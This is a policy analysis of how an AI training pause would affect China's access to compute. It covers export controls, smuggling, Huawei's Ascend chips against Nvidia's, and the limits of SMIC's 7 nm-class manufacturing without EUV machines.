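The United States has already used chip sales in bargaining with China. President Trump allowed H200 sales after trade negotiations and a summit with Xi Jinping, so looser export controls would be a natural request for China to make in return for a pause.

A million Nvidia H200s would increase the 1.8 million H100e that China had, excluding rentals, by more than half. A million B200s, which the United States does not currently allow China to buy, would add 2.5 million H100e. IFP estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. It also estimates that sales of older Nvidia chips would greatly reduce this lead.

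Such sales could also slow the growth of the American stock. IFP calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, because the two chips use the same memory. This assumes memory factories are already running at full capacity, which might not be true if a pause reduced demand.

One objection is that imports would take customers from Huawei and slow China's own industry. IFP expects Beijing to prevent this by requiring some buyers to use Chinese chips, so that imports would add to domestic production without replacing it. Beijing's handling of the H200 supports IFP's view, but it also suggests that China might not use much of the relief it won. Officials allowed H200 imports for training. A pause would ban the largest training runs, so officials would have less reason to approve imports unless they wanted companies to stockpile chips for when training resumed.

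Of the published proposals, the MIRI treaty comes closest to offering China relief from export controls, since it would permit chip sales between members without requiring them. Plan A leaves open who would supply China with chips. Amodei's plan would tighten export controls.

All three would make smuggling harder. The MIRI treaty and Plan A would track new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and the Chip Security Act, which Amodei supports, would make exported chips easier to trace. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 480,000 H100e into China in 2025. At that rate, tracking that worked from the first day would keep almost 1 million H100e out of China over a two-year pause, but would make little difference over three months. China could end up with more compute if it gave up smuggling in exchange for legal sales, but under Amodei's plan it would lose the smuggled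 chips and get nothing in return.

Overseas rentals may shrink even without a pause. Under the American rule of November 2026, data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one customer across several linked sites. The penalty for continuing without a licence is "future export restrictions". An operator that already has all the chips it needs might accept that, at least for a while.

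A pause would also make the remaining rentals less useful. Chinese companies could no longer use them for large training runs, and Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad could make it difficult to serve mainland customers from Malaysia. The companies could still use the rentals to serve customers in other countries.

Chips already smuggled into China would be harder to deal with. Under the MIRI treaty, owners would have to declare all but the smallest clusters, whether or not their chips were smuggled. Selling smuggled chips is not illegal inside China, but owners who declared them might expose their suppliers to American prosecutors. An amnesty could help. Without one, inspectors would have trouble telling whether the declarations were complete, because the low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate differ by 1.3 million H100e.

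## Huawei's Ascend chips compared with Nvidia's

Foreign governments can cut off China's chip imports and its rental of chips overseas, but they have much less control over the chips that Chinese companies design and make at home. Huawei's Ascend chips account for about four-fifths of the computing power from these domestic chips. Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and each one is much less powerful.

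### One chip against another

Epoch AI compares the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, with Nvidia's B300. The 950 has a peak speed of 2 PFLOPS (2 × 10^15 operations per second) with 4-bit numbers (FP4). The B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS, 6.75 times as much.

A 4-bit number (FP4) can take only 16 values, while an 8-bit number (FP8) can take 256. Numbers with fewer bits need less memory and simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them each second. Developers can often run a finished model in FP4 with little loss of accuracy. Training is more sensitive to rounding errors, so developers mostly train with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

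Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches 1 PFLOPS in FP8, about half the speed of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in this format, so it is about five times as fast as the 950. The gap is wider in FP4 because switching from FP8 makes the B300 nearly three times as fast but only doubles the 950's speed. The fivefold gap in FP8 is the better guide to training.

The gap is smaller still in memory bandwidth. The 950DT moves 4 terabytes per second, half as much as the B300 and about as much as an H100. Bandwidth matters most for decoding, the stage of inference in which a model generates its answer piece by piece. Before that, the model processes the user's text in a stage called prefill, which takes more arithmetic and less memory traffic. Huawei sells the 950PR, which has slower and more plentiful memory, for prefill, and the 950DT for decoding and training.

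### How a fourfold gap becomes a 26-fold gap

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips totaling 880,000 H100e, or about 0.59 H100e per chip, and Nvidia's at 5.9 million chips totaling 23 million H100e, or about 3.9 H100e per chip. Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips, and each is on average about 6.6 times as powerful, so their total computing power is about 26 times Huawei's. Nvidia's average per chip is higher than the B300's 2.5 H100e because the company has also begun shipping its faster Rubin chips.

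Epoch AI also estimates how many chips of each type Huawei will make. Each 950 counts as about 0.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), which implies about 0.8 H100e for each older 910C.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Approximate total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 160,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nearly 40% of the total comes from the 910C, which Huawei builds with foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. A pause that began in 2027 would start just as Huawei lost part of its supply.

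These estimates are uncertain, but even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei produces only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia. The gap could grow. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, while Nvidia would produce nearly 100 million. The Huawei figure excludes chips made with smuggled memory or the slower memory used in the 950PR, so actual output would probably be higher.

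### The Council on Foreign Relations forecast

McGuire reached a similar conclusion in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In his aggressive scenario, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but their combined computing power still falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In his median scenario, Huawei makes half as many chips each year, and its computing power falls to 1% of Nvidia's by 2027.

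Huawei's share falls even though its output grows. In the aggressive scenario, the computing power Huawei produces roughly triples in two years. For its share to drop from 5% to 2%, the computing power Nvidia produces would have to grow about eightfold. McGuire assumes that Nvidia makes 2.25 times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, so the remaining factor of about 3.5 has to come from better chips.

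Huawei has done better than McGuire's median scenario. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips, which matches McGuire's aggressive scenario, and its estimate for 2026 is halfway between the median and aggressive scenarios. But Huawei's share in 2026 is still below 4%.

McGuire's forecast for 2027 may be slightly too pessimistic about Huawei, though Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia after accounting for recent changes in both companies' plans. He assumed that all of Huawei's chips that year would be 950s, but Huawei now plans to launch a chip twice as fast early in the year. If Huawei made only that chip in 2027, its share in the aggressive scenario would be about 4% instead of 2%. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which McGuire expected to enter production in 2027, has also reportedly been delayed to 2028.

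### Huawei's roadmap after September 2026

Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the specifications that Huawei published at its annual event in September 2025 for three generations of chips, each of which would be twice as fast as the one before. At the same event a year later, Huawei brought some of the launch dates forward. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The whole 960 series was originally planned for the fourth quarter.

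The table combines Huawei's plans with Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia. Those for the Rubin Ultra are estimates.

| Chip | Launch | FP4 speed (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | Already shipping | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 35 | 22 |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 8 | 14.4 |
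| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2028 | 38 | 31 |

Epoch AI and McGuire both compared Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's 950 and expected the gap between the companies' best chips to reach about 17-fold in 2027. If Huawei's 960DT arrives on its new date, the gap will be about ninefold for most of that year.

Huawei's 960DT would still be more than four years behind Nvidia. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) gives its FP8 speed as 2 PFLOPS, almost exactly that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

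The 960PR may be faster than Huawei first planned. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that its FP4 speed is double what had been expected. If the expectation was the 4 PFLOPS in the 2025 roadmap, the chip would reach 8 PFLOPS. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) supports this reading, describing systems of 15,488 chips that reach 120,000 PFLOPS, or about 7.7 per chip. An H100e count based on 8-bit speed could miss this improvement.

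Launch dates are a poor guide to how many chips Huawei can make. The company has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it cannot meet demand in China, and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admits supply is too short. The 960DT could make the shortage worse. It needs 288 GB of memory, three times as much as Epoch AI expects in the 950DTs that ship this year, but does only twice as much arithmetic. If memory is the limit, switching from the 950DT to the 960DT would cut the total computing power of the chips Huawei can make by about a third.

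The large systems built around the new chips are also not arriving much earlier than planned. Huawei's 2025 plan was to release its 960 system in the fourth quarter of 2027. Huawei will now release the air-cooled version in the third quarter and the liquid-cooled version in the fourth, according to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026).

### What the price rise does to value for money

Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar as the 950DT, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The equal bandwidth per dollar made the 950DT look like a reasonable buy for decoding.

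Huawei has since raised the 950DT's price by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The article gives no price in dollars, but if the old price was $20,000, the new one would be $32,000, and the B300 would offer 5.4 times as much FP4 speed and 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar. If the old price was about $23,300, the new one would be about $37,300, and those multiples would be 6.3 and 1.9.

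Chinese buyers cannot legally import a B300, so they compare the 950DT with the chips they can get. On the mainland, an H200 costs more than $100,000, including its share of the server's cost, and does about twice as much arithmetic as a 950DT. Even after the price rise, Huawei's chip may be the cheaper way to buy computing power in China, which helps explain why Huawei could raise the price so much.

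### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei's strongest answer to Nvidia is to link many more chips into one system. Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods* reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has argued that this lets the company compete on whole systems despite its weaker chips. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, agrees that the effective gap is narrowing.

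Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks and has about as much computing power as 300 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's standard rack of 72 Blackwell chips has about as much as 180 H100s. Huawei's system is about 1.7 times as powerful, but it uses more than five times as many chips and 16 times as many racks.

Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 of these systems to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that they use the 910C chip. If each has 384 chips, together they are equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100s.

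The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can link up to 8,192 chips, or about 4,100 H100e, equivalent to 23 of Nvidia's Blackwell racks. Huawei can also join many of these systems into a larger cluster. One with 256,000 Ascend 950s is under construction, according to the company's announcement in Media OutReach Newswire, *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). It would have about 130,000 H100e, less than half of what xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had in late 2025, by McGuire's figures.

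Large systems help because training chips spend much of their time waiting for data from other chips. Engineers measure the loss with model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a cluster's peak speed that goes into useful calculations. Huawei executives said in September that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in conventional clusters. 李 reports their claim that the company's new network raises MFU from 20% to 35% in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

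*首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出* (黄, 2026) reports another figure from the same event that is harder to accept. In a Huawei simulation, large linked systems raised MFU to 2.75 times that of ordinary eight-chip servers. If communication takes 40% of the time, removing all of it would make training only 1.67 times as fast. Faster communication alone could produce a 2.75-fold gain only if communication took at least 64% of the time. The increase from 20% to 35% is more plausible, but it is also Huawei's own figure.

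Huawei could not close the gap through better utilisation alone. Even if its 2026 chips ran at an impossible 100% of their peak speed and Nvidia's ran at only 20%, Nvidia's would still do about five times as much useful work.

In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot do this with 8,192 chips, so it connects 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a system. Each chip can send 1 terabyte per second into the network, slightly more than a Blackwell chip, but data for a distant chip may have to pass through congested links. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published measurements that would show how much this slows the system.

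How much it matters depends on the work. Many current models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides the model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Engineers can spread the parts over a large Ascend system so each chip has less to store and calculate. The system can perform well if their software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips, but otherwise adding chips mostly increases congestion.

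Linking so many chips also takes a lot of power. Huawei's planned 960 system has 4,096 chips, according to *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026). It uses 5,500 new optical units in place of 48,000 conventional ones, and 董 reports that this saves more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts per chip, separate from the power the chips use for calculation. Optical parts also break down, and a system with thousands of chips has far more of them than a single rack. Huawei says the new units double the time its system runs between failures.

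China may be able to supply the power these systems need, since McGuire considers it at least equal to the United States in electricity generation. Chip supply is a tighter limit. Even in his aggressive scenario, Huawei would build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 racks. Huawei advertises clusters of up to a million chips, but one that size would use two-thirds of its 2026 output.

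### Have developers trained frontier models on Ascend chips?

There is no good public evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model entirely on Ascend chips. The best-known attempt was DeepSeek's, with its R2 model. Huawei sent engineers to help, but Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still train largely on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run models. That number is half of Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's 2026 production.

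Huawei gives a more favourable account. According to 黄, the company says developers have trained more than 40 models from scratch on Ascend chips with its CANN software. This suggests that training on Ascend is workable, but the total doesn't separate small models built for one industry from large general ones. Small models avoid the hardest problems, which appear when tens of thousands of chips have to work together for weeks.

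Tests also suggest that Ascend chips fall short of their ratings. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. The 910C's peak speed is about 80% of an H100's, so the H100e count overstates its performance by about a third.

Better software can make the same hardware much faster. Epoch AI cites a test in which one Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. If Huawei's current software leaves much of its chips' speed unused, its engineers could make large gains without new hardware.

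Huawei has made some progress in attracting outside developers. The Ascend 950 supports the way of organising calculations that CUDA uses, so developers should find it easier to adapt programs written for Nvidia chips. Huawei has also made much of CANN open source. CANN now has 5,270 active developers a month, and 李 reports that 61% of them work outside Huawei, the first time outsiders have been the majority.

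Epoch AI thinks improvements to Ascend could reinforce themselves. Chinese labs that cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to use Ascend, and they find faults that Huawei can fix. A better Ascend would then attract more users. But for now, the labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

### Other Chinese designers

Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also increasing production of AI chips. If Huawei keeps its share of about four-fifths of Chinese output, Chinese designers will together produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, just under 5% of Nvidia's output. The percentage would be slightly lower if the comparison included Google, AMD and other American designers.

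Smaller Chinese chip designers compete with Huawei for scarce Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so their growth does not simply add to the national total. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of the HBM from CXMT, China's leading memory maker, to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as its rivals expand. Having several designers still makes China less dependent on one company's designs.

### What a pause would change in chip design

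Designing an AI chip takes years, so a three-month pause would hardly affect either company's chips. If the pause began in January 2027, Huawei might launch the 960DT before it ended, but very few of the chips would reach data centres in that time. At 2026 rates, Huawei would produce the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s during the three months, and Nvidia about 5.75 million.

A two-year pause would give Huawei time to launch the 960 series and the 970. On paper, the gap between the companies' best chips could shrink from about 17-fold at the start of 2027, when Rubin would be competing with the 950, to less than fivefold at the end of 2028, if the 970 were competing with the Rubin Ultra. But Nvidia also expects to ship its next generation, Feynman, in 2028. If Feynman were twice as fast as the Rubin Ultra, the gap would be more than ninefold. The 970 would also add little to China's compute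 stock by the end of the pause, because Epoch AI expects it only in late 2028. Most of the Ascend chips Huawei made during the pause would be 950s and 960s.

The pause could affect Huawei's software more than its chips. Model designs might change less while nobody could train a larger model, and Huawei's engineers could use the time to make the company's CANN software work well with existing designs. DeepSeek and other customers would keep reporting faults in inference. But Huawei would get no practice with the largest training runs, where its record is weakest. Nvidia would lose that practice too, though it has already supported many such runs. When training resumed, Chinese labs might find Ascend much better for running models but still unreliable for training them.

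Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 980 in 2029 and the 990 in 2030. The 990 would be its first AI chip with LogicFolding, a way of stacking logic dies. If FP4 speed kept doubling with each generation, the 990 would reach 32 PFLOPS, slightly less than Nvidia's Rubin in 2026. Huawei would still be about four years behind, and by 2030 Nvidia could be shipping Feynman's successor.

Volume would probably matter more than speed by that point. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory. That would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output and more than half of Nvidia's 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. After a five-year pause, China could have far more computing power than American companies used to train the models of 2026, even if it was still well behind the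 United States in new chips.

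## SMIC's advanced nodes without EUV machines

Huawei's recent Ascend chips used logic dies from TSMC as well as SMIC. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies through a shell company, in breach of export controls. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected this stockpile to run out by about June 2026. Since then, Huawei's output has depended on what SMIC and a few newer Chinese factories can make with DUV machines.

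SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, is the third generation of its 7 nm-class technology. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it for the Ascend 950 and 960.

### Printing lines finer than the machine can draw

Engineers measure fine patterns by their pitch, the distance from one line to the next. An immersion DUV machine can print lines about 76 nm apart in one exposure. The finest wires in N+3 are only 32.5 nm apart, according to Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, who cut through a Kirin 9030 and measured its layers. Those measurements suggest that SMIC makes these wires by self-aligned quadruple patterning, which works roughly as follows:

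1. The DUV machine prints temporary ridges 130 nm apart.
2. The factory coats the ridges with a thin film and etches it back, leaving a strip of film on each side of every ridge.
3. It removes the ridges. Each ridge leaves two strips, so the lines are now about 65 nm apart.
4. It treats these strips as new ridges and repeats the process, which halves the distance to 32.5 nm.
5. The strips run in long unbroken lines, so the factory uses more masks (the stencils for each exposure) to mark where the wires should stop.
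6. It etches the finished pattern into the wafer and fills the trenches with copper.

SMIC needs only one round of strips for the next two layers of wiring, at 38 and 40 nm. This technique, called double patterning, can go down to about 38 nm.

Most of the masks are used for the cuts in step 5. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, chentfred describes an October 2024 patent application in which SMIC aims for a pitch of 24 nm. A single layer would use one mask to print the ridges and up to four more to cut or block the lines.

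Each extra mask adds a round of coating, exposing, etching, cleaning and measuring, and the exposure takes time on the DUV machines, which SMIC cannot easily replace. Suppose a wafer needs 50 exposures on one node and 60 on the next. If the DUV machines are the bottleneck, they will finish a sixth fewer wafers on the newer node, enough to cancel out a 20% gain in density.

Extra steps also reduce yield. If 20 additional steps each spoiled 1% of the dies, about 18% would be lost. The masks for one layer have to line up to within a few nanometres, and an uneven film in step 2 makes the final lines uneven too. Ahmad and Wagner found that the finest wires in N+3 alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide. Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* notes that errors in the position of line edges become more serious as a factory relies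 more on multipatterning.

### Why the density gap is likely to last

SMIC's N+3 process has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the 224 million of N3P, the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. N+3 is slightly denser than TSMC's older N6, which has about 108 million, but TechInsights found it well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

SMIC achieved part of this density by changing the circuit layout. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3 uses only two fins (the upright slivers of silicon that carry current) in each transistor, places electrical contacts directly above the transistor's active area, and leaves narrower gaps between neighbouring circuits. SMIC has now used most of these methods, so its next node will depend more on lithography.

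Density is also a poor guide to efficiency. Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's low-power phone core does 20% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while using 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for the Kirin core. Some of this difference comes from Apple's better core design, and some from TSMC's newer process.

Epoch AI expects SMIC's next node, N+4, to be about 20% denser than N+3, at 137 million transistors per square millimetre. Ahmad and Wagner reach almost the same figure by working out which dimensions SMIC could still shrink. Their version of N+4 would probably need quadruple patterning on two more wiring layers. They think each change is plausible, but that the changes together would make N+4 harder to develop than N+3.

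For the node after that, N+5, they estimate about 164 million. SMIC would have to move power wiring to the back of the wafer, which involves thinning the wafer and aligning new patterns with the circuits on the front.

Meanwhile, TSMC plans to begin production of its 1.6 nm-class A16 process by 2028 and its 1.4 nm-class A14 process by 2029. By Epoch AI's figures, A16 will fit more than 250 million transistors into a square millimetre, a little under twice as many as N+4. Epoch therefore expects a roughly twofold gap through 2030, assuming that Chinese companies will not have EUV machines in production by then.

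### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

The smaller dies in the Ascend 950 help Huawei most while SMIC's process is new and has many defects. The table applies the yield formula, e^(−AD), to the dies in the 910C (665 mm²) and the 950 (400 mm²) at three defect rates.

| Fatal defects per cm² | Yield of 665 mm² dies | Yield of 400 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 67% |

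A standard 300 mm wafer fits about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. At 0.2 defects per square centimeter, about 21 of the larger dies would work, enough for ten 910Cs, or about 8 H100e. About 64 of the smaller dies would work, enough for thirty-two 950s, or about 16 H100e. SMIC can therefore get about twice as much computing power from a wafer by making 950s, even though each one is weaker than a 910C.

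SMIC does not publish its yields. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports an older estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that about 20% of SMIC's 7 nm chips were fully functional. If the estimate was for 910C dies, there were about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. Designers can salvage some faulty dies by switching off the broken parts, so more than 20% may have been usable.

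Analysts disagree about whether N+3 is good enough for AI chips. In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged N+3 unviable because data-centre dies are much larger than phone dies and would have low yields. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggested that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give reasonable yields and large volumes. Huawei has chosen this approach. The number of 950s it is expected to ship this year is evidence that SMIC can make the dies in volume, but not that it can make them cheaply.

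### How many advanced wafers China can make

Estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of three or more. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues made what they called a conservative forecast that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Five months later, TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cited a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that all of China was producing fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month. According to Nikkei's sources, the goal is 100,000 within one to two years, and Beijing wants to add another 500,000 by 2030.

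Some of the difference may be the gap between what SMIC's machines could process and what they produce. A rough estimate of demand fits the lower number better. If SMIC made all the logic dies for Huawei's expected 2026 output of Ascend chips, with 0.2 defects per square centimetre and a quarter of the chips failing in packaging, it would need about 8,000 wafers a month. Making 50 million phone processors the size of the Kirin 9030 would take about 12,000 more. Together, these would use all of Nikkei's 20,000 wafers but only a third of the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026. SMIC's customers say they are short of capacity, which also suggests the lower number.

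*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's factories as a more immediate constraint than chip design. SMIC expects the AI chip supply chain to stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*, November 2026). TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) put capacity utilization in August at 93.7% for SMIC and 102.8% for Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. Those figures include both companies' older nodes, so they are only indirect evidence of a shortage at 7 nm.

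Memory can be what limits Huawei even while smaller designers wait for SMIC's wafers, because Huawei is SMIC's biggest customer and can get enough wafers for the few Ascends it has memory for. Beijing could also shift wafers from phone chips to AI chips. Patel and colleagues point out that Xiaomi and Oppo can still have their processors made at TSMC, so China would not run out of phones if SMIC made fewer phone chips.

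Morgan Stanley is more pessimistic about SMIC's future output than Patel and colleagues. According to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, the bank expects SMIC to make at most 18,000 wafers a month for AI chips by 2027 because of its low yields. Even that would be enough for about 5 million Ascend 950s a year, or 2.6 million H100e, on the same assumptions about defects and packaging. This is about three times Huawei's expected output for 2026. If Huawei had unlimited memory and SMIC devoted 80,000 wafers a month to the 950, output would be about 11.5 million H100e a year, half of what Nvidia will produce this year.

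### Factories linked to Huawei

SMIC is no longer the only Chinese company preparing to make 7 nm chips. Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, plans to start with a few thousand wafers a month. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* reports that SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker, helped with the development. Heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* gives the end of 2026 as the target date. Huali may not have to develop the process from scratch, since SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the group on government orders, according to Ahmad and Wagner.

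Less is known about the factories that would work mainly for Huawei. RCR Wireless' *China aims to triple AI chip output* cites a 2025 Financial Times report that one was due to open by the end of that year and two more in 2026, and that together they could eventually exceed SMIC's capacity for AI chips. Huawei denied planning to make chips itself, but Patel and colleagues believe it owns and runs the factories. By February 2026, TrendForce was describing one Huawei-linked company, PengXinWei, as a base for research and pilot production, and another, Dongguan Guangmao, as aiming to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. None of these reports gives a monthly wafer count, so it would be unwise to add much to capacity estimates for these factories yet.

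TSMC is far larger than SMIC. Its newest node, 2nm, is set to reach 100,000 wafers a month (TechNode, *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers*, 2026), more than Patel and colleagues forecast for all of SMIC's advanced nodes in 2027.

### Putting more dies in each package

A designer with low-density silicon can still build a faster chip by using more of it. Huawei plans for the Ascend 970 to be four times as fast as the 950, but N+4 would increase density only 1.2-fold. If Huawei got the rest of the speedup from extra silicon, the 970 would need about 2,700 square millimetres of logic, or nearly seven dies of the current size instead of two. A better circuit design could reduce the area needed.

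Dies in the same package can exchange data faster than dies in separate packages, which helps with training. But seven dies take three and a half times as much of a wafer as two, so putting more dies in each package does not increase the total computing power SMIC can produce. It could even reduce that total, because one bad connection can ruin a package full of good dies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. If that means each of the two logic dies has an 87% chance of surviving, only about 38% of packages with seven dies would work.

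Packaging is one of China's stronger industries. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. But TSMC is also making its packages bigger. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans to go from packages of 5.5 reticles in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028, where one reticle is the size limit for a single die. Nvidia can fill the extra space with dies twice as dense as Huawei's.

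### Stacking logic with LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term approach is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two or more logic dies and joins them face to face through thousands of tiny copper pads, a technique called hybrid bonding. Signals can then take a short vertical path instead of crossing the whole die, so the chip can run faster or use less power.

Huawei is trying LogicFolding on phone chips first. It says its partly folded 2026 Kirin fits 54% more transistors into the same footprint, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock speed. The first Ascend with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030.

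Phone chips are much easier to stack than AI chips. They are small and use perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip uses hundreds and has to get rid of the heat from both layers. In Epoch AI's yield example, if 70% of 137-square-millimetre Kirin dies work, about half of two-die stacks will have two good dies. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and about 1% of stacks.

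Huawei would avoid much of that loss if it tested the dies before bonding them. Some machines can pick out good dies and place them one at a time, but Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends more on machines that bond whole wafers, which can put a good die on top of a bad one. Smaller dies would also reduce the loss. With 400-square-millimetre dies and 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 20% of untested stacks would have two good dies.

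China can import most of the machines needed for a two-layer stack because American export controls do not cover them. A third layer would need vertical wiring, and some of the equipment for that is controlled.

Huawei says LogicFolding will give it the equivalent of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. It gets this figure by counting the transistors in every layer but the area of only one. Ahmad and Wagner adjusted the roadmap to the density measure other foundries use and got 215 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030 and 295 million in 2031. By Huawei's method, an AMD chip due in 2026 reaches 460 million. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, two years before Huawei does so in an Ascend. With two layers of A16, Feynman would reach more than 500 million, nearly four times the density of an unstacked Ascend on N+4.

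A stacked chip also uses two dies' worth of wafer in the footprint of one. Stacking therefore gives Huawei better chips, but it doesn't give China more computing power per wafer, apart from any gain in clock speed.

### What SMIC could gain during a pause

The table assumes a pause that begins in January 2027. The wafer figures cover all advanced products, including phone chips. They range from Nikkei's figure of 20,000 a month to the 80,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2027, held constant. The yields are illustrative and assume that SMIC cuts its defect rate from 0.2 per square centimetre to 0.1 after two years and 0.05 after five.

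| Length of pause | Advanced wafers made | Yield of 400 mm² dies at the end | Density of SMIC's best node (million per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 60,000 to 240,000 | 45% | 113 |
| Two years | 480,000 to 1.9 million | 67% | 137 |
| Five years | 1.2 to 4.8 million | 82% | 164 |

Three months would change almost nothing, since Epoch AI allows about five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip.

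Over two years, yield would matter more than density. Raising yield from 45% to 67% would give SMIC about 50% more working dies from each wafer, while the denser N+4 process would arrive with the Ascend 970, too late to affect many chips. SMIC could also gain on TSMC in yield, because TSMC has less room to improve. But engineers find and fix defects by running large numbers of wafers, so SMIC would learn more slowly if its customers ordered less.

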